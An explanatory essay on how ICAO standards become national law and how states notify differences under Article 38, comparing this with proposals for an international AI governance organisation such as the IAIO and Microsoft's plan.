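# The ICAO model for AI: international standards with notified national differences

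## How an ICAO standard becomes national law and how a state departs from it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets technical rules for civil flight between countries, but it does not itself regulate airlines, airports or pilots. ICAO adopts common standards, its member states write them into their own law, and a state whose rules depart from a standard must declare the difference so that other states know about it. Since 2023 researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, and ICAO has become a common example in that debate. In *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on institutions that might serve as models for AI, Microsoft grouped ICAO with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It listed defining global standards, as ICAO does, among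 the functions that AI needs.

### Why the states at Chicago wanted uniform rules

Governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually known as the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944. Article 1 recognizes that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, and Article 11 requires foreign aircraft to obey the air regulations of the state they are in. These two rules alone would have made long flights awkward, because an aircraft crossing four countries could have faced four sets of requirements for radio, markings, crew licenses and right of way. The signatories stated in the preamble that they wanted aviation to develop "in a safe and orderly manner" and without friction between nations.

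In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, the contracting states undertook to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" wherever uniformity would help air navigation. They charged ICAO with adopting standards on a list of subjects that includes airport markings, air traffic control, airworthiness, licensing, charts, customs procedures and accident investigation. The list ends with any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that may come to seem appropriate, so ICAO can take up a new technology without a new treaty. The scheme does not cover military, customs or police aircraft. The states committed to uniformity only as far as practicable, and each kept the power to make law for its own airspace, which is why there is a procedure for declaring differences.

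ICAO's 193 member states all sit in its Assembly, which elects 36 of them to the Council, the body that adopts standards. ICAO publishes more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) in 19 Annexes to the Convention. Each Annex covers a subject such as meteorology, aerodromes or the operation of aircraft, and some have several volumes.

The Assembly defined Standards and Recommended Practices early on. A Standard is a specification whose uniform application states recognize as necessary, and to which they will conform. A Recommended Practice is one that they recognize as desirable, and to which they will endeavor to conform. Article 38 of the Convention requires states to notify ICAO of differences only from Standards, though the Assembly has urged them to report differences from Recommended Practices as well.

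### From expert panel to applicable rule

In spring 2025 the Council adopted amendments, which ICAO announced on 7 April, on satellite navigation, airports, heliports, weather services and wireless connections between safety systems inside an aircraft. The wireless rules are a useful example. Replacing cables with short-range radio saves weight, but these radios share the 4,200 to 4,400 MHz band with radio altimeters, the instruments that measure an aircraft's height above the ground. A badly designed transmitter on one aircraft could disturb the altimeter of another, possibly one registered in another country. ICAO's letter announcing the new rules to governments, *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume V* (2025), includes their procedural history.

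| Step for the wireless provisions | Date |
|---|---|
| Preliminary review by the Air Navigation Commission | 16 May 2023 |
| Letter consulting states and international organizations | 1 June 2023 |
| Final review by the Commission | 2 May 2024 |
| Adoption by the Council | 28 March 2025 |
| Letter announcing the adoption | 14 April 2025 |
| End of the disapproval period; effective date | 4 August 2025 |
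| Deadline for notifying differences | 27 October 2025 |
| Applicability date | 27 November 2025 |

A panel of radio spectrum specialists wrote the draft. It went first to the Air Navigation Commission, the technical body that recommends SARPs to the Council. The Commission has nineteen members, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page. Article 56 requires them to have experience in "the science and practice of aeronautics", but states nominate the candidates and the Council appoints them. The Commission handles 17 of the 19 Annexes, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

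After its preliminary review, the Commission sends a draft to states and industry and revises it in response to their comments, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard* in ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation. For the wireless rules, 69 states replied, a little over a third of the membership, along with five international organizations. ICAO classifies replies by fixed conventions. In another 2025 consultation letter, it told governments that it would treat "no objections" as agreement without comment and "no comments" as no indication of position. Adoption typically comes about two years after the first proposal.

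The Council then votes. Most of its decisions need a simple majority of members, but adopting an Annex requires two-thirds under Article 90, or 24 of the present 36, at a meeting called for that purpose. Article 54 directs the Council to follow the chapter containing Article 90 when it acts on amendments to the Annexes. It also directs the Council to designate the standards as Annexes "for convenience", a phrase that separates them from the treaty itself. An amendment to an Annex needs no ratification, whereas an amendment to the Convention must be approved by two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratified by at least two-thirds of the member states. Even then, it binds only the states that have ratified it.

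States instead have a collective veto. Under Article 90, an Annex or amendment takes effect within three months of its submission to them, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority registers disapproval in the meantime. With 193 members, that takes 97 objections. For the wireless rules, the Council allowed a longer period of sixteen weeks from the date of the letter. Governments could object to all or part of the amendment, and ICAO warned that it would not count a failure to reply as disapproval. A state that dislikes a draft but cannot find 96 other states to object therefore cannot stop it from becoming an ICAO Standard, and can only decline to follow it at home afterwards.

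The Convention provides only for a standard to become "effective". The Council sets the later applicability date in its resolution of adoption. The text is settled and the veto has lapsed by the effective date, but states have until the applicability date to follow the rule or declare that they do not. The gap was under four months for the wireless provisions, but the Council can make it much longer. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) includes new airport rules on obstacle limitation surfaces, the imaginary planes above which buildings and masts near a runway should not rise. These rules took effect in August 2025 and become applicable in November 2030.

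Between those dates, the state transposes the standard, writing it into national law or regulation. In ICAO's list of steps for the wireless amendment, the state first identifies the rule-making procedure it needs. It then draws up an implementation plan, drafts and formally adopts the regulations, files any differences with ICAO and publishes the significant ones. ICAO's regional template for the airport rules, the *Sample Implementation Task List*, has separate columns for provisions applicable in 2025, 2026 and 2030, and its first task is a consultation before the effective date. ICAO reminds governments that compliance also requires facilities, trained staff, equipment and some means of enforcement, so a state can copy a Standard word for word into its regulations and still have a difference to declare.

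Governments can use these stages together to accept an international standard while departing from part of it at home. In March 2026, the European Union decided not to register disapproval of a set of ICAO changes known as Amendment 20, and to comply with them. It also decided that if EU legislation still differed from the changes after their date of application, ICAO should be notified of the difference, based on a paper from the European Commission that the EU's Council would discuss and approve.

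### Article 38, clause by clause

Article 38 applies when a state "finds it impracticable to comply in all respects" with a standard, finds it impracticable to bring its rules into full accord with an amended standard, or "deems it necessary" to adopt rules that differ from a standard "in any particular respect". Even a small divergence counts, and so does a divergence in practice when the written regulation fully matches the standard.

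Article 38 lets each state decide for itself whether it "finds" compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to adopt a different rule. The article contains no test of cost or technical difficulty and gives ICAO no power to approve or refuse. The second ground allows even a rich state with an excellent regulator to differ because it prefers its own rule. The convention of the World Meteorological Organization has a comparable opt-out from technical requirements, but a member that uses it must give reasons. Article 38 requires only the notice, although ICAO's form has a column for reasons. Other states have some recourse under Article 84, which allows the Council to decide disputes over the Convention and its Annexes that negotiation has failed to settle, subject to appeal. A state could in principle argue there that another had pleaded impracticability in bad faith, but the wording of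 Article 38 gives such a claim very little support.

Notice must be "immediate". When a standard is amended, the article also requires a state that does not change its own rules to tell the Council within sixty days of the amendment's adoption, or to indicate what action it proposes to take. That deadline can pass before the period for disapproving the amendment under Article 90 has ended. For the wireless rules, the sixty days ended on 27 May 2025, ten weeks before the disapproval period closed, so a state following the treaty strictly would have declared its position on a text that a majority of states could still have rejected. In practice, ICAO allows more time. It asked states to report by 27 October, a month before the rules became applicable, any differences that would exist on the applicability date. It also asked for notice of any that arose later, so a state that amends its law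 in 2029 in a way that departs from the Standard must give notice then.

The last clause requires the Council to notify all other states of the difference immediately. ICAO says the purpose is safety, because governments, airlines and service providers need to know where national rules depart from the Annexes. States can file on paper or through the Electronic Filing of Differences system, which is on a restricted website that is open to all member states and also used for ICAO's safety audits. For each difference, ICAO asks for a clear description, the reasons, and any date by which the state plans to comply. An extract from the national regulations is not enough, because ICAO normally passes the notice on in the state's own words and foreign readers have to understand it.

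ICAO sorts differences into three categories, which the limit on wireless power illustrates. Amendment 91 caps the combined radiated power of all such transmitters aboard an aircraft at −20 dBm, a hundredth of a milliwatt. A state with a lower cap would report a Category A difference, meaning a more exacting requirement. A state that protected altimeters equally well with another kind of rule would report Category B, a requirement different in character. Category C covers weaker rules, partial implementation and no implementation. A difference is therefore not necessarily a shortfall, and a count of differences is of little use in judging safety unless their categories are known. A state that neither designs nor builds aircraft, and has no regulations on the subject, need not notify differences from the design standards in Annex 8.

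Pilots and airlines cannot access the restricted site. They use the Aeronautical Information Publication, the official manual in which each state sets out its airspace, airports and procedures. Annex 15 requires states to publish their significant differences there. This duty is wider than the one in Article 38 because it also covers Recommended Practices and the detailed operating instructions that ICAO issues as Procedures for Air Navigation Services. According to ICAO, those Procedures do not have the status of Standards, and states have no obligation under Article 38 to notify differences from them. Airlines and other operators are responsible for knowing about all these published differences.

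### What a difference is not

A difference resembles a treaty reservation, but the two have different legal effects. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, to exclude or modify the legal effect of some provisions for itself, and other parties can object. A difference applies only to a Standard in an Annex, so a state cannot use one to depart from any article of the Chicago Convention, including Article 38. A state can file a difference decades after joining and withdraw it once its law meets the Standard, and the Chicago Convention provides no procedure for objecting.

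When an aviation authority exempts one airline from a rule for six months, it does not create a difference, because the national rule still matches the Standard. But Article 38 refers to "practices" as well as regulations, so an authority that granted the same exemption to every applicant, year after year, would create a difference even if its written rules matched the Standard.

Disapproving an amendment under Article 90 does not count as notifying a difference under Article 38, as ICAO tells governments in each adoption letter. A state that voted against a standard in the Council, registered its disapproval and lost must still file a difference if it does not intend to comply.

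A state is in plain non-compliance when it departs from a Standard without notifying the difference. Another state with the same gap in its rules that has notified it is using a liberty the Convention gives it. The state that gave no notice has broken its duty to notify and, on ICAO's reading, the Standard too. ICAO describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. The same sentence appears in ICAO's *Amendment 40 to Annex 15* (2018), so this is a settled position of the organization.

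A state's silence during the disapproval period thus counts as acquiescence in the text, and its silence afterwards leaves it bound by the Standard. It is less clear whether silence also amounts to an assurance that the state complies. The Convention does not address the point, and ICAO's form has a separate line for declaring that no differences will exist, which would be redundant if filing nothing meant the same. The cautious reading is that a silent state must meet the Standard, but that other states cannot tell from its silence whether it does.

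### Two limits on the freedom to differ

Article 12 obliges a state to keep its rules on flight and maneuver over its own territory uniform with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent", which leaves room for differences. Over the high seas, the only rules that apply are the ones ICAO has set under the Convention. No state is sovereign there, so there is no local law, and two airliners approaching each other in mid-ocean cannot each follow a national rule on who gives way. This makes the Council almost a legislature for the high seas. Twenty-four of its members can change the rules of the air over most of the planet's surface, and unless 97 states disapprove, the change binds even those that opposed it. This ban on differences covers only how aircraft fly. On the ordinary reading of Article 12, a state's differences on pilot licensing or aircraft maintenance still hold when its aircraft are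 over the high seas.

Article 33 also limits the freedom to differ. A state must recognize another's certificates of airworthiness and crew licenses as valid, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. A country that files a difference because its medical examination for pilots is stricter keeps its right to recognition. If the examination is laxer, the country loses that right even if it files the difference, though other countries may still accept its licenses. Some rules are neither clearly stricter nor clearly laxer than the standard, so somebody has to judge whether they are equivalent. The Convention leaves that judgment in the first instance to the state being asked for recognition.

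Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and pilots. If an aircraft or pilot fell short of an international standard when certified or licensed, the certificate or license must list every shortfall, and the aircraft or pilot may fly internationally only with the permission of each state entered. These rules do not apply to Standards that involve no certificate or license. A state whose runway signs or aeronautical charts depart from the Annexes must notify the difference and publish it if it is significant, but its pilots and aircraft are still entitled to recognition abroad.

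## What makes states comply or declare that they do not

Article 38 requires a state to tell ICAO when it departs from a Standard but gives the state no reason to comply with that Standard. Pressure to comply comes from ICAO's audits, from foreign governments that can ban a state's airlines, and from companies with money at stake. Many states have failed even to notify ICAO of their differences.

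### The filing record

More than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying their differences and notifying ICAO of them, according to ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019). The figure came from ICAO's safety and security audits, and ICAO had already given it as background to a study that went to its Assembly in 2013. The results to the end of 2015, in ICAO's *USOAP CMA* (2016), were slightly worse. The newest results, in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, run to the end of 2024.

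| Share of states with the problem | End of 2015 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No effective system for notifying differences | over 75% | about 40% |
| Significant differences not properly published for pilots and airlines | over 80% | 80% |
| No adequate procedure for keeping regulations in line with the Annexes | over 70% | about a third |

Notification to ICAO has improved considerably, but publication for pilots and airlines has hardly changed. The 40 percent is approximate because ICAO's published figures differ. Its audit report puts the share of audited states with an effective system at over 60 percent, but the Council's paper for the 2025 Assembly, ICAO (2025), puts the share with deficiencies at more than 40 percent. The Council also reported that 43 percent of states met the notification requirement for airworthiness. In the audit report, 43 percent is the share that used the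 online filing tool, which is less demanding than meeting the requirement.

By June 2024, 188 of the 193 member states had notified differences electronically, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). A state can be among the 188 and still have failed to notify most of its differences. Counting the unreported differences would require comparing each country's law and practice with more than 12,000 provisions.

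ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a paper for the 38th Assembly in 2013, gives the Council's explanation for the failures. Most of the states that failed had no effective procedure for assigning the work and consulting the other bodies involved. ICAO was amending the Annexes so often that governments struggled to keep up. Some Standards were ambiguous. Translation made this worse, as did the use of performance-based Standards, which set a result without prescribing how to reach it. ICAO's own guidance was unclear about what counted as a difference. The Council also accepted that some governments gave aviation a much lower priority than health, education and poverty.

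ICAO published states' notices of differences late. It issued them in paper supplements to the Annexes, some of which appeared 8 to 45 months after an amendment became applicable, or 22 months on average. The Council conceded that the delays may have discouraged states from filing.

Nearly all of these explanations concern capacity. Later evidence mostly supports the Council's account, although the Council consists of governments and was writing to governments, so it had some motive to describe neglect as difficulty. In its latest audit report, ICAO found that 45 percent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff. Richer regulators also find the work awkward. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes an online workshop in July 2025 where officials from 15 European states discussed the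 practical problems of filing differences from Annex 9. That Annex covers border and customs formalities, so the aviation authority has to collect information from several other agencies.

### What an oversight audit examines

ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in 1999, after a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine a state's regulatory system and leave the inspection of airlines to the state. They look for eight "critical elements", which range from a basic aviation law and qualified staff to regular surveillance and the correction of safety problems. They use a standard list of questions to test these elements across eight areas, including aircraft operations, airworthiness and accident investigation. The 2020 edition of the list, which ICAO used for its 2022–2024 audits, has 790 questions.

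The state has to support its answers with evidence. Where the evidence is insufficient, the auditors issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". ICAO then calculates a score called effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with satisfactory answers to 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 percent. The world average at the end of 2024 was about 68 percent. States were better at writing aviation law, where they averaged 78 percent, than at resolving safety problems such as rule violations, where they averaged 57 percent.

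The audit can also expose differences that states have not filed. States must keep checklists recording how far they comply with each provision of every Annex except the one on security. An entry becomes a formal difference only when the state confirms it in the electronic system, so a checklist may contain gaps that the state has admitted but never notified. Auditors also ask for proof of compliance in practice. If a state has copied the Standard on surveillance into its regulations and reported full compliance but has no records of inspections, the auditors will issue a finding, although the state must still file the difference itself. Auditors will miss many smaller departures because the audit has only 790 questions.

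Audits are infrequent. ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that pace it would need about sixteen years to cover every member. It selects states partly by risk and adds narrower audits and follow-up visits, but the gaps can still be long. Nigeria's audit in 2023 was its first since 2016, and its score rose from 67.1 to about 70 percent, according to Nigerian Flight Deck's *Nigeria scores 70 in just concluded ICAO USOAP CMA* (2023). States can also ask for a delay, and such requests postponed ten safety activities between 2022 and 2024. ICAO's current audit manual allows it to respond with a mandatory request for information and then, if appropriate, a Significant Safety Concern.

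ICAO issues a Significant Safety Concern, its most serious safety finding, when a state lets an airline or other certificate holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. A low audit score alone does not trigger one. ICAO identified eleven between 2022 and 2024. Nine remained open at the end of that period, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

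The public sees much less of ICAO's audit results than governments do. In 2008, authorized officials of other states could obtain a country's full confidential audit report, while the country chose whether the public saw the whole report or a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). ICAO now publishes worldwide results every three years on its *USOAP CMA Results* page, but it keeps the detailed results on the restricted website where states file differences.

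ICAO is more secretive about its parallel security audits. At the end of 2024, 24 significant security concerns remained open in 11 states, and ICAO posted them only on a secure portal. States had dealt with 17 others before ICAO posted them. Governments may therefore act to avoid exposure even when only other governments would see the findings, though some would presumably have fixed a serious weakness in airport security anyway.

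### Why the penalties come from other states

The Chicago Convention gives ICAO no power to fine a state or ground an airline for breaking a Standard. Under Article 54, the Council reports infractions to the member states, and to the Assembly if a government fails to act after notice. The Assembly can suspend a state's vote, but only over unpaid contributions or default in a formal dispute. ICAO also depends on the governments it audits. They agree to the audits in a memorandum of understanding, pay the budget and lend experts. In the latest cycle, 31 states lent staff on short-term assignments. Governments would probably cooperate less if a bad result led to a fine.

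Foreign governments can do more, because they control access to their own airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed other countries' regulators since 1992. It places a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO Standards on licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start flights to the United States. Those already flying there can continue but cannot expand, and US airlines cannot sell seats on their flights under a US code. The rating covers the whole country, so even a well-run airline faces these limits because of its government's failings and has a strong reason to lobby for reform. Some AI proposals have borrowed this kind of conditional market access.

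The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline certified by a state, and it considers ICAO's audits along with inspections of aircraft at European airports. China's Civil Aviation Law of 1995 includes Article 33's minimum-standards test for foreign certificates and crew licenses.

Declaring a shortfall does not exempt a government from the American, European or Chinese measures. Filing a notice can even be a risk, since it shows foreign regulators where to look. In its 2013 paper, ICAO's Council proposed making information on differences easier to obtain, but it also wanted a way to prevent the information from being misused.

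Thailand took ten years to recover fully from a failed audit. ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015 and found serious faults in how the country certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines that spring, and ICAO made its Significant Safety Concern public on 18 June. Thailand created a new regulator in October. On 1 December the FAA lowered the country to Category 2, but later that month the European Commission decided against a ban. The new regulator recertified Thai international airlines, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA, which makes its own assessment, did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

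The Japanese and South Korean penalties probably hurt Thailand more than the American one. Japan and South Korea were important markets, whereas Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015, before the downgrade. A ban gives a country a strong incentive to comply only if its airlines use the market or want to.

### The 2026 guidance on enforcement

ICAO's latest legal work on compliance deals with individual violations and does not address Article 38. Its Legal Committee met from 26 to 30 October 2026, according to ICAO's *40th Session of the Legal Committee* (2026) page, and endorsed guidance on the duty in Article 12 to prosecute people who break the rules of the air. ICAO described enforcement as "inconsistent" and said coordination was often lacking, according to *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, a summary by the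 aviation research firm CAPA.

The committee proposed an online platform through which one country could notify another of a possible violation and find the official responsible. It also advised that states could meet their duty through administrative penalties, civil actions or education, as well as criminal prosecution. ICAO described the committee's tools as "facilitative and non-binding" in its closing statement, reprinted in *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (Thome, 2026). The task force on Article 12 first met in November 2021, according to ICAO's *Legal Committee 38th Session Draft Report* (2022), so agreement in committee took almost five years. The ICAO Council has yet to consider the proposals.

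### Whether declared differences do any good

Supporters of Article 38 can argue that the right to differ keeps states in the system. A state that cannot afford to rebuild a runway is still bound by all the other Standards, and other states learn about the runway from its notice. The near-universal use of electronic filing gives this view some support, as does the Council's 2013 observation that the number of notices had risen significantly.

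Four-fifths of states have trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the manual that pilots and airlines use, so the people most exposed to a departure may never learn of it. A skeptic could therefore object that Article 38 gives governments a respectable way to depart from Standards, through notices that few people read. But it is less clear that Article 38 causes the departures. Auditors mostly find missing inspectors, missing training and weak follow-up, and a government without inspectors would not hire them just because it lost the right to file a difference.

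There is better evidence on whether audits improve oversight, but it is mixed. Among states audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.3. Overall, the average gain was 4.9 points, which ICAO took as a sign that the program works. For 2022–2024 alone, the Council's 2025 paper lists 25 gains averaging 11.2 points and 17 losses averaging 17.0, so the average change was slightly negative. These results may not be typical, because ICAO selects states partly by risk, but they show that oversight can get worse. In 2016, ICAO attributed falling scores to the loss of experienced staff, political instability and air traffic that had outgrown the regulator.

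The effect of audits and bans on accidents is harder to establish. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. Accidents fell even as traffic grew, but the projection assumes that without audits the rate would never have fallen below its earlier low. Over the same decades, manufacturers built more reliable aircraft with better warning systems, airlines improved their training, and insurers and national regulators made their own demands. ICAO credits its audits, but also technology and other oversight measures. To isolate the effect of audits or bans, researchers would need to compare states under such pressure with similar states that were not, and ICAO's worldwide accident totals do not allow that.

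## What the AI proposals take from ICAO and what they leave out

Researchers who proposed ICAO as a model for AI in 2023 borrowed its common standards, its audits of governments and the penalties that other states impose, but not Article 38, which lets a state depart from a standard if it declares the difference. Neither of the two main proposals includes such a procedure for AI standards, although one leaves states some freedom in how they meet them.

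### Two proposals with overlapping authors

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments might create. One would assess the science, another would spread access to AI, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper's existing examples of this type are ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

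Ho and colleagues argued that international standards would spare each national regulator the work of devising its own safety rules and put pressure on governments that had none. Monitoring would matter where states could gain by undercutting each other. In the mildest form of monitoring, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and FATF go further by examining how governments regulate. Inspectors might also visit large data centers, much as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

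A notice of difference is close to self-reporting, since the state writes it. But Ho and colleagues discussed self-reporting only as a way to check compliance, and did not consider what a government should do once it has decided not to comply. They also suggested that states could restrict AI imports from countries the proposed AI organization had not certified, and compared this to flight bans on countries without "ICAO-certification". The comparison is loose, because ICAO audits states but does not certify them.

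A month later, in August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues 2023) proposed a much more detailed design, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states. Robert Trager, of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), led the group, and he, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers. Two of its twelve authors were at Microsoft, which published its own collection on the subject the next year. These overlaps make ICAO's frequent appearance in this debate weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

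### What the IAIO would require

The IAIO would cover civilian AI only, as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Its minimum standards would apply first to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, where Trager and colleagues thought states had the most interests in common. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. This division of labor follows ICAO's, but Trager and colleagues also favored it because international inspectors working inside leading AI companies might learn the companies' training methods and spread them to rivals.

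As one possible set of standards, they sketched three licensing regimes that every certified state would have to operate.

| Who or what needs a license | Example of a threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, for development and deployment | More than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training | Details of the data, training and hardware go to the regulator in advance; the firm or a third party evaluates the risks; the regulator oversees access and security |
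| A firm that trains large models | A level of computing power still to be set | The firm shows that its systems are secure, follows guidance on sharing models and documents its past compliance |
| A data center or its operator | More than 1,000 data-center-grade chips | The operator refuses service to unlicensed firms and projects, accounts for its chips and reports customers who train frontier models |

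These regimes reinforce each other, because a company that tried to train a large model without a license would have trouble finding a data center willing to risk its own license. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which goes beyond ICAO's audits, but the home government would still have to impose any penalties.

The proposed sanctions restrict trade. Participating states would admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to uncertified states. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods, and says that export-control systems would have to develop further.

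A stronger version of the IAIO would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept importing from uncertified countries would put its own certificate at risk. Aviation has no such duty, so a government may leave the cost of enforcement and the disputes it causes to others. The paper treated the duty as optional and warned that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few important markets could reduce it to the weaker version or end it. But *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack on GovAI's website, made a ban on imports from uncertified jurisdictions one of the standards and left only the export ban as a possible addition.

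Export limits would meet resistance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centered framework and blames export controls and "technological blockades" for shrinking the room for cooperation. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the IAIO paper, later co-led the program behind the report. Many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, which have an obvious interest in opposing American chip controls, but a global IAIO would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

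### Borrowings from shipping and finance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also audits its member states and leaves penalties to others. If a country falls short of important standards, foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away. Ships from compliant countries can also face inspections and delays after dealing with a non-compliant country's ports. The IAIO's supply-chain rule would similarly affect companies in compliant countries. The FAA's downgrade of Thailand restricted Thai airlines, but the IAIO's rule could also restrict imports from a German manufacturer that used AI from an uncertified country in its machines. Trager and colleagues cited parts of maritime regulation as evidence that requiring countries to write enforcement into domestic law can work.

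The proposals take from FATF the idea of judging results as well as laws. FATF assesses countries against eleven "immediate outcomes", so a government that passes good laws but never applies them should do badly. It also publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak measures. In Microsoft's collection, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that banks elsewhere typically impose higher costs and delays on clients from listed countries, so the penalty does not depend on a foreign government deciding to act. The IAIO would have no such automatic sanction unless states accepted the duty to enforce.

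The evidence that these models succeed is weaker than the proposal suggests. Trager and colleagues reported that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but acknowledged that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The rise shows that governments adopted the rules, but not whether criminals laundered less money. For aviation, they noted that annual accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. Like ICAO's own accident figures, this comparison cannot isolate the organization's effect.

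FATF also offered a way to start without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989, and it has no legal status of its own. Trager and colleagues thought the IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organization or a public-private partnership, and that a small group of states might begin alone. They left how standards would be created to later negotiation, so their design has no equivalent of the two-thirds vote in ICAO's Council or of the period in which a majority of members can reject an amendment.

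The lack of a treaty may also explain why the IAIO proposal does not discuss Article 38. A difference notified under Article 38 releases a state from a Standard that would otherwise bind it. If no treaty binds states to the IAIO's standards, a government does not need a release from one it dislikes, because it can ignore the standard and go without a certificate.

### Microsoft's collection and its one mention of differences

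Microsoft set out its own plan in the 2024 collection. A network of national AI safety institutes would write common standards, and each developer of a highly capable model would answer to its home government. Other countries could then recognize that government's approval. The company said it was building on ICAO and FATF, particularly on how governments apply global standards locally. Its plan also resembles the recognition of foreign certificates under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. Microsoft would benefit from a single approval valid in many markets, since it sells AI models and the computing power to run them.

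Morse was more cautious about when to copy ICAO. If governments still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, she suggested a scientific panel like the one on climate change. If they agree on the risks and good practice would be enough to control them, they could use a standard-setting body such as the Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks. She reserved the ICAO and FATF models for cases in which some risks are clear but governments expect some states to refuse to follow the standards. Even then, she warned, outside enforcement works only if other states or markets have reason to punish violations. By this test, the IAIO would be premature for any risk that the main AI powers still dispute.

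David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz do discuss notified differences in their chapter on ICAO. They explain that a state may lodge a difference but has a practical motive to bring its rules into line eventually, because other states may withhold approvals from its airlines. They draw no lesson from this for AI, but it shows that aviation already combines the right to differ with the threat of losing market access, while the AI proposals have adopted only the threat.

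### How much freedom a certified state would have

Trager and colleagues wrote that societies' values differ and that governments could have flexibility in the "precise regulatory mechanism" by which they carry out a standard. They also wrote that the IAIO would certify states that achieve and maintain "full compliance". These statements are consistent if a standard sets a minimum result and lets each government choose the method.

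ICAO's three categories of difference show how far a state could depart from the IAIO's minimum standards. A state with stricter rules (Category A) would exceed the minimum and keep its certificate. A state that reached the same result by another method (Category B) should also keep its certificate, provided the assessors accepted the method as equivalent. A state with weaker or partial rules (Category C) would lose its certificate, whereas under Article 38 it could notify ICAO of the difference and remain in good standing.

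Few states would pass ICAO's audits if passing required full compliance, and even the leading AI regulators might have failed such a test under the IAIO. By 2024, as Microsoft noted, the US government required notice of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵. If the IAIO had adopted the 10²⁴ threshold used as an example in its proposal, the European threshold would have been ten times too high and the American one a hundred times too high. The example was expected to change, but any fixed number would raise the same problem for governments that had already legislated.

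### An illustration: the late incident report

Two American laws already set different deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry. In the following invented example, an international standard adopts the 72-hour deadline and a country called Norland keeps a 15-day rule. Under a system like ICAO's, Norland might file this notice:

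| Entry | Norland's notice of difference |
|---|---|
| Standard | A developer must report a serious AI incident to its national regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. |
| Category | C: less protective than the Standard. |
| National rule | A developer must report within 15 days of discovery. Norland defines a serious incident as the Standard does. |
| Reasons | The regulator has no staff on duty at weekends. Parliament also wanted developers to investigate the cause before they report. |
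| Planned compliance | From 1 January 2029, developers will send a short first report within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days. |

The definition of a "serious" incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Two countries with the same 72-hour deadline could still receive reports of very different events if they defined "serious" differently. Documented AI incidents range from security failures to violations of privacy, and the World Internet Conference report, using OECD data, counts about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024.

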